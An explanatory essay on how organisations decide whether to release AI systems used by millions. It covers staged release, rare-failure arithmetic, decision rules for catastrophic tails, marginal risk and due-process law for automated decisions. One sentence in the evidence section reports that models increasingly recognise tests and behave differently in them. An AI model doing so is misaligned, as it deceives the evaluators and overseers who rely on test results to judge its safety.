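# Deciding Whether to Release AI Systems Used by Millions: Catastrophic Risk, Dignity and Due Process

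## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

A release decision is an organisation's choice about whether, when and on what terms to put an AI system into use among the public. The organisation may be a company with a new chatbot, or a public agency with software that picks out benefit claims for a fraud check. It can release the system widely or with limits, delay it, cancel it, or withdraw it after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unresolved questions about the most advanced general-purpose systems, uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the procedures that settle "whether, how, and under what conditions" a system is released.

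### The options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access at which an AI system can be released: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through the cloud or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model), downloadable, and fully open. A fully closed system concentrates power in its owner's hands, while the owner of a fully open one has little control over misuse.

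The levels differ most in what the organisation can still do after release. With a hosted system, the company runs every copy on its own computers and can change it or switch it off. Once a company has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and taking down the official download does not remove the copies people already have.

Staged release relies on the control a developer keeps by hosting its system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version that starts with a small, selected group of deployers (organisations that put the system to use) and gradually expands. This gives the developer more time to find faults, and any that surface harm fewer people. A developer that plans to publish the weights can offer API access first, then make the weights available for download if the trial period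 leaves it confident that the wider risk is minimal.

Restricted access can look the same from outside, but the developer has no plan to widen it. The developer vets users or writes licences that forbid certain uses, and may keep those limits permanently. Delay allows time for more tests or better safeguards, but it also postpones whatever good the system would have done. Cancellation probably leaves the least trace, since an organisation has little reason to announce a product it has decided not to release.

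Developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company before releasing them to the public. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to do this than about public launches.

### From candidate to rollout

The process usually begins with a candidate, which is a trained model together with the instructions, tools and filters that the organisation plans to release with it. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test it on standard sets of tasks, and a red team (people whose job is to make the system misbehave) looks for faults that those tasks miss. Company safety frameworks commonly call for a first round of capability tests before any safeguards are in place, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so that the testers know which capabilities the safeguards will have to restrict.

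Engineers then add safeguards, such as refusal training, misuse filters or limits on access, and the testers test the system again. This time they estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains given how well the safeguards actually work. Some developers write up the result as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety team or review panel makes a recommendation, and a named executive, or a body such as a board committee, accepts it, rejects it or asks for more. If the decision is to release, the developer gives the system to a few users and then to more, while staff watch for problems.

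Several of these steps repeat. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation must reassess the risk after each round of safeguards. If the risk is still too high, the organisation adds safeguards, halts the release or recalls a system already released. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, has the same loop in four steps. A company that has signed the Code identifies the risks, analyses each one, determines whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market.

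A release decision depends on what counts as acceptable risk. Older safety-critical industries often sort risks into three bands: intolerable, tolerable only after every reasonably practicable reduction, and low enough to leave alone. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Some also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible test for a single release but flawed as a standing rule. If each company takes its rivals' latest models as the baseline, the baseline rises with every launch, and the total risk can grow a lot even if no single release adds much.

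In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who makes the final release decision or can veto it. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores rate only documents, and a company may well have a clear chain of command that it has never written down, but an outsider cannot tell whether it does.

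Outsiders take part mostly as advisers. Independent evaluators may test the candidate system, and some companies have ethics boards, advisory committees or trusts. Signatories of the EU Code must describe whether input from outside parties, including governments, influences the decision to release, and if so, through what process. A company can meet this requirement by reporting that there is no such influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's acceptance of risk before release. The people who will use the system or live with its effects usually have no part in the decision.

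Monitoring after release can also test the judgement that led to it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes past conversations, stripped of identifying details, and has the candidate model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the misbehaviour in those replies, which gives a predicted rate for each type. After release, the same grader runs on real traffic. Most predictions came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In the worst miss for one model, GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of a behaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Someone who had approved the release based on that prediction would have learned of the error only because the company measured again.

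### Why large reach changes the problem

A system that fails once in a million conversations sounds very safe. At a billion conversations a day, it fails 1,000 times a day:

1,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1,000

The billion is a round figure, but it is the right order of magnitude. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A conversation usually holds several messages, so there were fewer conversations than messages. ChatGPT then had over 700 million weekly users. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

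Reach multiplies the benefits too, so the thousand failures are no argument against release by themselves. A thousand wrong dates in history answers are a nuisance. A thousand replies that encourage self-harm are something else. The more awkward consequence of scale concerns testing. If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, and the testers run *m* independent conversations, their chance of seeing it at least once is

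1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, and a test of a million has a 63% chance. If the failure occurs once in ten million, a million test conversations have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, yet at a billion conversations a day it would happen about 100 times daily. Even if a million test conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be about three per million at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures a day.

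This arithmetic is a large part of the case for staged release. Ten thousand early users who each hold ten conversations a day will produce 1.4 million conversations in two weeks. Standard evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). But early users may differ from the general public, and a small pilot is unlikely to reveal the rarest failures.

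For some failures the daily count is the wrong thing to look at, because one is already too many. Jones and colleagues therefore define an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of *n* queries draws out the behaviour:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The probability of getting harmful output varies by query, since a skilled attempt to extract a recipe for a poison gas is far more likely to succeed than an idle question about chemistry. Even if the probability were one in a billion for every query, the chance of at least one success in a billion queries would be 63%. The paper's method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test to a larger number of queries. When it was used to forecast misuse across 90,000 queries from a test of 900, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, which is useful, although 90,000 is far fewer than a billion.

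Reach also matters in law. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted by the medical-device consultancy Emergo by UL, includes significant impact on the Union market due to the reach of general-purpose models.

### What the decision has to weigh

Catastrophic tails are outcomes that are very unlikely but so harmful that they can dominate the total risk. The standard tool for assessing them is expected loss, the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its size. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths adds as much to that sum as the certain loss of 100 lives. Company frameworks focus on these harms, chiefly from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own.

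Average failure rates can hide harm to subgroups, such as minors or speakers of one language. Suppose all 1,000 daily failures fall on a group that accounts for 1% of conversations, or ten million a day. The group's failure rate is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the published average. Only a minority of company frameworks cover matters such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

Dignity is each person's standing as someone whom others may not treat merely as a data point or a means to an end. Due process is the procedural side of dignity, and it requires notice of a decision, reasons for it, a hearing, and a way to have errors corrected. A claimant who loses a benefit because a system wrongly flagged them for fraud still has a legitimate complaint, even if the system is 99% accurate.

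A release decision is legitimate in the normative sense if the company or agency making it has the right to make that choice for others, and in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right. A company could estimate every risk correctly and still be unable to justify why it should be the one to decide.

There is no agreed method for adding up an AI system's different risks. Risk managers in other fields sometimes use a weighted sum, or accept a new risk if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that such methods carry over easily to a mix of physical, economic, social and rights-based harms, and they leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. If it should, a single failing could block a system that would help millions. Under a weighted sum, a system that treats a few thousand people unfairly could still be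 released because its risk of catastrophe is low.

### General models and systems that decide about people

A general model, such as the one behind a chatbot, responds to whatever its users ask, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Much of the danger comes from people who misuse the model or rely on it too much. A decision system has the narrower task of producing a score, a flag or a ruling about a particular person, who often did not choose to deal with it and may not know it exists. Because the task is fixed, the system's operator can in principle count the errors and see whom they affect.

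The two also have different histories. Companies began to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced general models only in 2023, and 16 developers promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Public agencies had to give reasons for their decisions and defend them in court long before they used software to help make them. Separate rules still apply to each. The European Commission's chapter covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind. Other laws cover a city council that uses a fraud-scoring tool.

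When an agency builds its tool on a general model, the developer decides whether to release the model and the agency decides whether to release the tool. The developer's tests may provide no evidence about how the model ranks benefit claims, so the agency needs its own.

### The evidence that reaches the decision-makers

Companies and governments base release decisions partly on test results, which show what a system did under chosen conditions. A red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Usage data come from real conditions, but they are available only after some form of release and cover only what someone thought to measure. For catastrophes that have never happened, there are no past cases to count, so decision-makers turn to risk models and expert estimates, whose accuracy depends on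 their assumptions.

Other evidence bears on what the organisation should do with the numbers. Ethical and legal theory gives reasons not to treat some harms merely as amounts to be added up. Written rules set out what a company or agency has committed to do, and surveys and public deliberation can show what people would accept, though public approval does not make a system safe. Case reports describe in detail how earlier releases went wrong, but usually not how common such failures are. The organisation's own records, where outsiders can see them, show what the decision-makers knew at the time. Combining evaluations, usage data, incident reports and other such sources into one coherent estimate of risk is an open problem, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so for now whoever approves the release has to combine them using judgement.

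## Weighing a rare catastrophe against everyday benefit

Whoever makes that judgement can follow one of several rules, and these can lead to different decisions from the same numbers. Suppose a company can release a model to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or keep it to itself. Full release brings a benefit of 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 50,000. Restricted release brings a benefit of 60 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same catastrophe. Keeping the model counts as zero for now. The units could be lives or millions of dollars, as long as benefit and loss use the same ones.

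### Five rules and one example

Subtracting the expected loss from the benefit gives the expected net value:

Full release: 100 − (0.001 × 50,000) = +50

Restricted release: 60 − (0.0001 × 50,000) = +55

Someone who follows this rule chooses restricted release by a narrow margin. A full release never produces the average of +50, since it ends at either +100 or −49,900. An insurer with thousands of independent policies can rely on averages because good and bad results even out, but a company that releases one model to the whole world gets only one outcome.

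Value-at-risk comes from finance. At confidence level α, it is the smallest amount that the loss *L* stays within with probability at least α:

VaR_α = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ α

Full release causes no loss in 99.9% of cases and restricted release causes none in 99.99%, so value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero for both. It would still be zero if the loss from a catastrophe were 50 billion. At the 99.95% level, it is 50,000 for full release and zero for restricted release, so whether value-at-risk favors restricted release depends on the level chosen.

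Conditional value-at-risk is the mean loss in the worst cases beyond the cut-off. At the 99% level, that means the worst 1%. Under full release a tenth of those cases are catastrophes, so the mean is 5,000. Under restricted release a hundredth are, and the mean is 500. The general formula is

CVaR_α = the minimum over *c* of *c* + E[max(*L* − *c*, 0)] ÷ (1 − α)

Here the minimum is at *c* = 0, which gives 50 ÷ 0.01 = 5,000 for full release. We can use this figure to decide only after someone sets a limit. With a limit of 1,000, restricted release passes and full release fails. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on when companies can rely on AI agents, requires the operator to fix the limit, the confidence level and the definition of loss before looking at the test results.

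A fixed ceiling caps the acceptable probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefit. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 allows restricted release but not full release, and a ceiling of 1 in a million allows neither.

Precautionary rules are for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. The strictest is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here, that means not releasing the system. But if the company had to choose between the two releases, maximin would favour the full one, because its worst outcome (−49,900) is slightly better than the other's (−49,940) and the rule ignores the tenfold difference in probability.

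A milder approach is Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues say that the suitability of such techniques for frontier AI is largely untested, but the idea is easy to apply to the example. If both probabilities are double the estimates, full release is worth 0 and restricted release +50. If they are ten times the estimates, the values are −400 and +10. If they are a tenth of the estimates, full release is better, at +95 compared with +59.5.

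| Measure | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected net value | +50 | +55 | 0 |
| Value-at-risk, 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 99% | 5,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Worst outcome | −49,900 | −49,940 | 0 |
| Expected net value, probabilities doubled | 0 | +50 | 0 |

Restricted release leads by five points in the first row, but full release comes out ahead if both true probabilities are less than eight-ninths of the estimates. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. The better argument for restricted release is that it stays worthwhile until the true probability is twelve times the estimate, whereas full release stays worthwhile only until it is twice the estimate.

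### Why averages of past losses mislead

The average loss from similar past releases is a poor estimate of expected loss when catastrophes are rare and there have been few releases. Suppose there were 100 past releases, each with the same risk as the full release above, and so an expected loss of 50. There is about a 90% chance that none of them ended in catastrophe, in which case the average loss is zero. If one did, the average is 500, and more catastrophes would raise it further, so the average can never be close to 50.

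The problem is worse when losses vary in size and have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are rare but not rare enough to be negligible. A common model is the power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(*L* > *x*) = (*m* ÷ *x*)^*a*

where *m* is the smallest loss and *a* sets how quickly large losses thin out. If *a* is 1.1, the worst one in 10,000 events account for about 43% of the expected loss. A sample of 1,000 events has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so its average will usually be too low and will then jump when a huge loss arrives. If *a* is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite and more data never settles it. Real losses have some upper limit, but the answer then depends on where the analyst puts it.

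Conditional value-at-risk measures the tail directly, but it has the same shortage of data. The worst 1% of a 1,000-case test is only ten cases, so *READY or Not* reports how many observations the tail estimate is based on, along with a confidence bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extrapolates from test queries to unseen ones, much as Jones and colleagues do. That works for chatbot queries because a developer can sample thousands of them, but it helps much less with a kind of disaster that has never happened.

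### Risk thresholds and the trouble with estimates

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that AI companies should state how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. Other industries do this. US aviation guidance sets a ceiling of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. UK nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per year.

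Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than expected loss alone would justify. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people must not exceed 1 in 100,000 divided by *N*². That gives a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred. If the units in the example were lives and the probabilities were annual, the ceiling for 50,000 deaths would be 1 in 2.5 trillion, and the probability under even restricted release would be 250 million times higher. But regulators disagree widely. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so an AI company has no standard figure to copy.

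A risk threshold is attractive mainly because it concerns harm itself, whereas a capability threshold concerns something that may or may not lead to harm. It also lets a company compare a cyber risk with a biological one in the same units. If the company sets the limit in advance, its managers will find it harder to persuade themselves afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable, though they may still be tempted to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or separate assessors for each step of a possible attack, so that no one person can steer the overall estimate.

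The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers do not fully understand why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues accept the objection and conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would first set a tolerable level of risk, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and use the result to set its capability thresholds. At release, it would rely mainly on capability tests. An error in the risk model would still produce an error in the capability thresholds, but people could debate the model well before a launch date.

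In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the yearly harm from each type of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI and multiply the rest by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through an API, lower for vetted access and possibly higher for open weights. Their cyberattack figures, calibrated to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, imply that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release to the public but acceptable to release to a vetted group. However, Anterola, Ball and colleagues chose many of the inputs for illustration, and they do not establish that any real vetting scheme reaches 1.5%. They found the evidence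 on biological weapons too thin to set a figure.

Poor estimates are also a reason to leave a safety margin. A company that will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 risk but thinks its estimate could be ten times too low should release only if the estimate is 1 in 10,000 or less. According to Ziosi and colleagues, company thresholds often have no such margin.

### Capping severe harms instead of pricing them

Expected loss gives a catastrophe a price, so a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. If the benefit of full release rose from 100 to 200, its expected net value would rise to +150 with the danger unchanged. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, reject this trade for severe harms. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, a score for an AI system in use:

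RADE = *U* − λ(*C* + Σ *pₖLₖ*)

*U* is the value of the requests the system completes correctly, and *C* is the cost of running it, retrying failed requests and having people review its work. The sum covers failures whose damage can be defensibly priced, such as a refund issued in error. Each has probability *pₖ* and damage *Lₖ*. The factor λ converts costs into the same units as value. The sum excludes severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error. The paper instead sets a budget for each severe harm, which is a maximum probability εₖ, and rules out any system that exceeds one, however high its score.

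In the example, a budget of 1 in 10,000 for the catastrophe rules out full release and leaves restricted release, which scores 60. With a budget of 1 in 1,000, both qualify and full release is chosen because it scores 100, although it is ten times as dangerous. Once a severe risk is within budget, reducing it further doesn't improve an option's score under RADE. Older industries close this gap with the middle of their three risk bands, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), in which an operator must keep reducing the risk until the sacrifice required is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Restricted release would be preferred under ALARP because it gives up 40 in benefit to avoid 45 in expected loss.

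Budgets also have to suit the scale of the release. RADE sets them per request, and a budget of one in a billion still allows one severe failure a day in a system that handles a billion requests daily.

The formula does not specify whose losses count. If *Lₖ* covers only refunds, fines and legal costs, a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no legal claim. Abbas and colleagues therefore count the damage to everyone a failure affects, and treat revenue as at best a rough proxy for the value users receive. They class harm to people who did not accept the risk as severe by default. They also want each budget met for every affected group, not only on average. This moves towards treating rights as limits on what an organisation may trade away.

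The operator has an interest in all these settings, because choosing lower losses and looser budgets makes more releases look acceptable. The paper proposes involving regulators, independent reviewers or the communities at risk, and at a minimum publishing the settings and explaining them.

### Absolute and marginal risk

So far the example has had only one company. Once there are several, the company has to decide whether to measure the marginal risk, which is what its model adds, or the absolute risk, which is the total. One reason to measure marginal risk is that, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, a model that only replicates what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than the total, because an evaluator can test people with and without the model.

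How much risk a release appears to add depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models, drawing on historical rates of similar events. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts this fixed baseline with one that rises as more dangerous models come out, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparison with standard tools such as internet search, and warns against using every available model as the baseline because some poorly protected ones are already in circulation.

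The example shows how small additions mount up. If ten companies each make a restricted release, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 0.001

That equals the risk of one full release, even though every company kept to a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The benefits may not grow as fast as the risk. If the ten products are so alike that together they provide only the benefit of 60 that one would have provided alone, the expected net value for society is about +10. Each company could still have calculated +55 by counting the benefit to its own customers.

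Adding up each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe can overstate the total risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that attacks the concept of marginal risk, concedes that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology, and that a second fatal disaster adds nothing to the first. A commenter gives an example of three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The total risk is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, but that doesn't justify accepting a risk of 89%.

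A company's safeguards can still be useful when a rival's model is dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may not know about the rival model, may find it hard to switch to, or may do more harm with both models than with either alone. For accidents, such as bad health advice, the harm is likely to grow with the number of people exposed. The paper compares the situation to a case where a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

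Companies reply that restraint by one developer achieves little if others carry on, and may hand the lead to someone less careful. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". The argument can be right, but it depends on what the rival does. Suppose the careful developer's release carries a 1 in 1,000 risk and its rival's carries 3 in 1,000. If the careful release has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping the rival's model off the market, it lowers the total risk. If the rival releases anyway, the total rises to about 4 in 1,000. A company that relies on this argument needs evidence that its release would displace the rival's and that the rival's model is worse. Any developer can believe that it is the careful one, and Williams and colleagues found that safety frameworks published by October 2025 did not explain how a company would check whether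 a rival's model is worse.

### The cost of not releasing

The table assigns a value of zero to not releasing the model, but the people who would have used it lose the 60 or the 100. Expected net value includes this loss, whereas a fixed ceiling does not unless whoever sets it has already considered the benefits. Koessler and colleagues say that those setting a ceiling should do so, and that larger benefits can justify a looser one. Shipping regulators have used company revenue to measure benefit, but it would be a poor measure for AI because much of the value of a scientific advance never shows up in the company's revenue.

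Ranking options by the ratio of benefit to risk leads to the opposite mistake. In the example, the ratio is 2 for full release and 12 for restricted release. A tiny trial with a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 0.01 would score 100, so choosing the highest ratio would mean doing almost nothing. Partly for this reason, Abbas and colleagues use a difference instead of a ratio. They compare a system that completes 20% of requests at one cent each with one that completes 90% at ten cents each, where each correct answer is worth a dollar. The first has the higher ratio, 20 against 9, but the second has the higher net value per request, 80 cents against 19.

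Withholding a model can also leave people exposed to dangers it would have reduced. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair those flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of such a model as a game between attackers and defenders. Public release gives both sides the new model at once, whereas an early release to defenders alone leaves attackers one generation behind while the repairs spread. The gap between the two sides' models matters most in this analysis, more than how capable the newest model is. Restricted release can then be better than either public release or withholding the model, provided that the model does not leak and the defenders use the time.

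A company can compare the benefit lost by delaying a release with the reduction in risk. If the benefit of 100 builds up evenly over a year, a three-month delay gives up 25. The delay breaks even if the extra work halves the 1 in 1,000 risk, because that cuts the expected loss from 50 to 25. The people a delay harms are harder to find than the victims of a bad release, because someone whom a better diagnostic tool would have helped in those three months will probably never know it.

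## What dignity, due process and legitimacy require

A budget for severe harms can limit how many benefit claimants a fraud-scoring tool wrongly flags. Claimants also need due process, because the budget gives them no way to show that their own flags are mistakes.

### How much procedure is enough

In the United States, the usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government need not hold an evidentiary hearing before it stops someone's Social Security disability payments. The Court called due process flexible and set out three factors that determine how much of it a situation demands: the private interest that the decision affects; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

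Richard Posner, a judge known for his economic analysis of law, reads the test as an instruction to minimise the combined cost of errors and procedure. On that reading, an extra safeguard is worthwhile for one person if

(reduction in the chance of error) × (loss from an error) > cost of the safeguard

Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that this sum goes wrong for software if a court does it one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to find a fault in a benefits program, and the fault cost one claimant $5,000. Her request for an expert fails the test. But if the same fault would cost 1,000 people $5,000 each, finding and repairing it saves $5 million. For *N* people, the condition is

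*N* × (reduction in the chance of error) × (loss from an error) > *F* + *N* × *v*

where *F* is the one-off cost and *v* is the cost per person. With human hearings, *v* is the problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine suspended school pupils, largely because schools would then have had to hold one for every later suspension. With software, most of the cost is *F*, since a corrected program costs almost nothing to reuse. An organisation whose system will decide millions of cases can therefore justify far more checking before release than any one claimant could demand afterwards.

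Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Unlike the US constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds only government, the GDPR also binds private companies.

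### Questions to settle before release

Before releasing a system, an organisation should know who will tell people that the system has judged them. When several organisations share the work, each may assume that another will do it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duties under Article 22 therefore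 fall on the agency as well as the lender. A company that sells fraud scores can no longer assume it is exempt because its customer's staff make the final decision, since they may simply follow the score.

Due process also concerns the reasons a person is given for a decision. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit company told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough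 to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

To give that kind of answer, an organisation must design the system to make it possible. Citron proposes audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each small decision the software makes. Without them, staff who receive a complaint may know no more than the claimant about what happened.

Whoever reviews the decision may trust the computer too much. Citron notes that courts usually disqualify a hearing officer only for a personal stake in the case, so an officer who habitually sides with the software can stay. She recommends training officers to expect errors and making them explain in writing how far they relied on the system. She also thinks agencies should not automate some policies, such as those that let people plead extenuating circumstances. For such a policy, the right release decision would be to cancel the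 tool, even if people could appeal its decisions.

Speed matters most to whoever has to live with a possible error until the dispute is resolved. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions and compare existing ways of handling disputes. These range from precise rules to open standards, and some guarantee only a procedure while others add substantive rights. Two of their examples, both American laws, divide the burden very differently. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a card issuer may not collect a disputed charge while it investigates, and it has at most 90 days to finish. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that wants protection from liability must promptly take down material after a copyright complaint, and the uploader has to object to get it back.

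Disability claimants were in the uploader's position. The government could stop their payments before holding a hearing, but a claimant who won received full back payment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. Back payment makes up for the lost money but not for an eviction in the meantime. An organisation that plans to act before hearing from the people affected should check which of its mistakes it could undo.

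### What the protections are for

*Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019) separates three kinds of concern about algorithmic decisions. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias. Dignitary concerns are about respect for the person as an autonomous human being. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate.

A very accurate system may still fail to respect dignity or due process. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 5% of eligible loan applicants, a new system wrongly refuses 1%, and the bank abolishes appeals when it introduces the system. If only errors matter, this is probably an improvement. But a refused applicant may object that nobody would listen to her. She may have a separate objection if the system relied on her browsing history, which may predict repayment quite well but not be a proper reason to refuse her a loan.

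Each concern also calls for different evidence. An audit of error rates can show whether a system is accurate and whether it makes more errors for one group than another, but it cannot give an applicant a chance to be heard. Kaminski concludes that only individual rights can fully meet the concerns about dignity and justification, and that regulators also need to oversee whole systems. That oversight is important because a right to complain does little for people who never learn that a system was used to judge them.

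### Whether dignity can be traded

The Mathews test requires a procedure only when its benefits justify its burdens. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), by contrast, holds that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off.

The case for treating dignity as a limit is clearest when the gains are small and widely spread. Suppose abolishing appeals saves ten million users five cents each, or $500,000 in all, and costs 300 wrongly rejected people $1,000 each, or $300,000. Abolition yields a net gain of $200,000, but no user needs five cents badly enough to justify refusing to hear the 300, and adding more users does not change that.

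The best objection is that a hearing for one person can come at the expense of someone with an equally serious claim. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* reports that adding human review to even a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. If a system wrongly rejects 100 people on its own and 130 with human review, requiring the review denies 30 more people something they were entitled to. Those people have dignity too, and a rule that forbids all trade-offs gives no reason to put the procedure ahead of them.

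This is a strong argument against a right to have a human overrule the machine for any reason, but a much weaker one against a right to learn the reasons for a decision, correct the facts and get a fresh answer. If a system has the wrong date of birth for someone, correcting the date and running the system again is unlikely to create new errors. An organisation can test different forms of review in a pilot and keep one that corrects more mistakes than it makes.

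EU law has a similar structure. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU said that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including trade secrets. But any restriction must respect the essence of the right, and the balancing must not leave the person with no information at all. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

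The most defensible position is probably to require a minimum of procedure that no benefit can override, with further procedure depending on the stakes and the burden it would impose. The minimum should include notice, an understandable reason and a real chance of correction, but usually not an oral hearing before a panel. The boundary is open to dispute, and people who fear a catastrophe will want to move it.

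### The right to decide for others

Even if a procedure is fair, there is still the question of why this particular organisation should run it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks what power is for, how it is used and who holds it. He holds that the right to govern people comes from democratic authorisation. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. An AI company governs in this sense when it decides which requests its chatbot will refuse.

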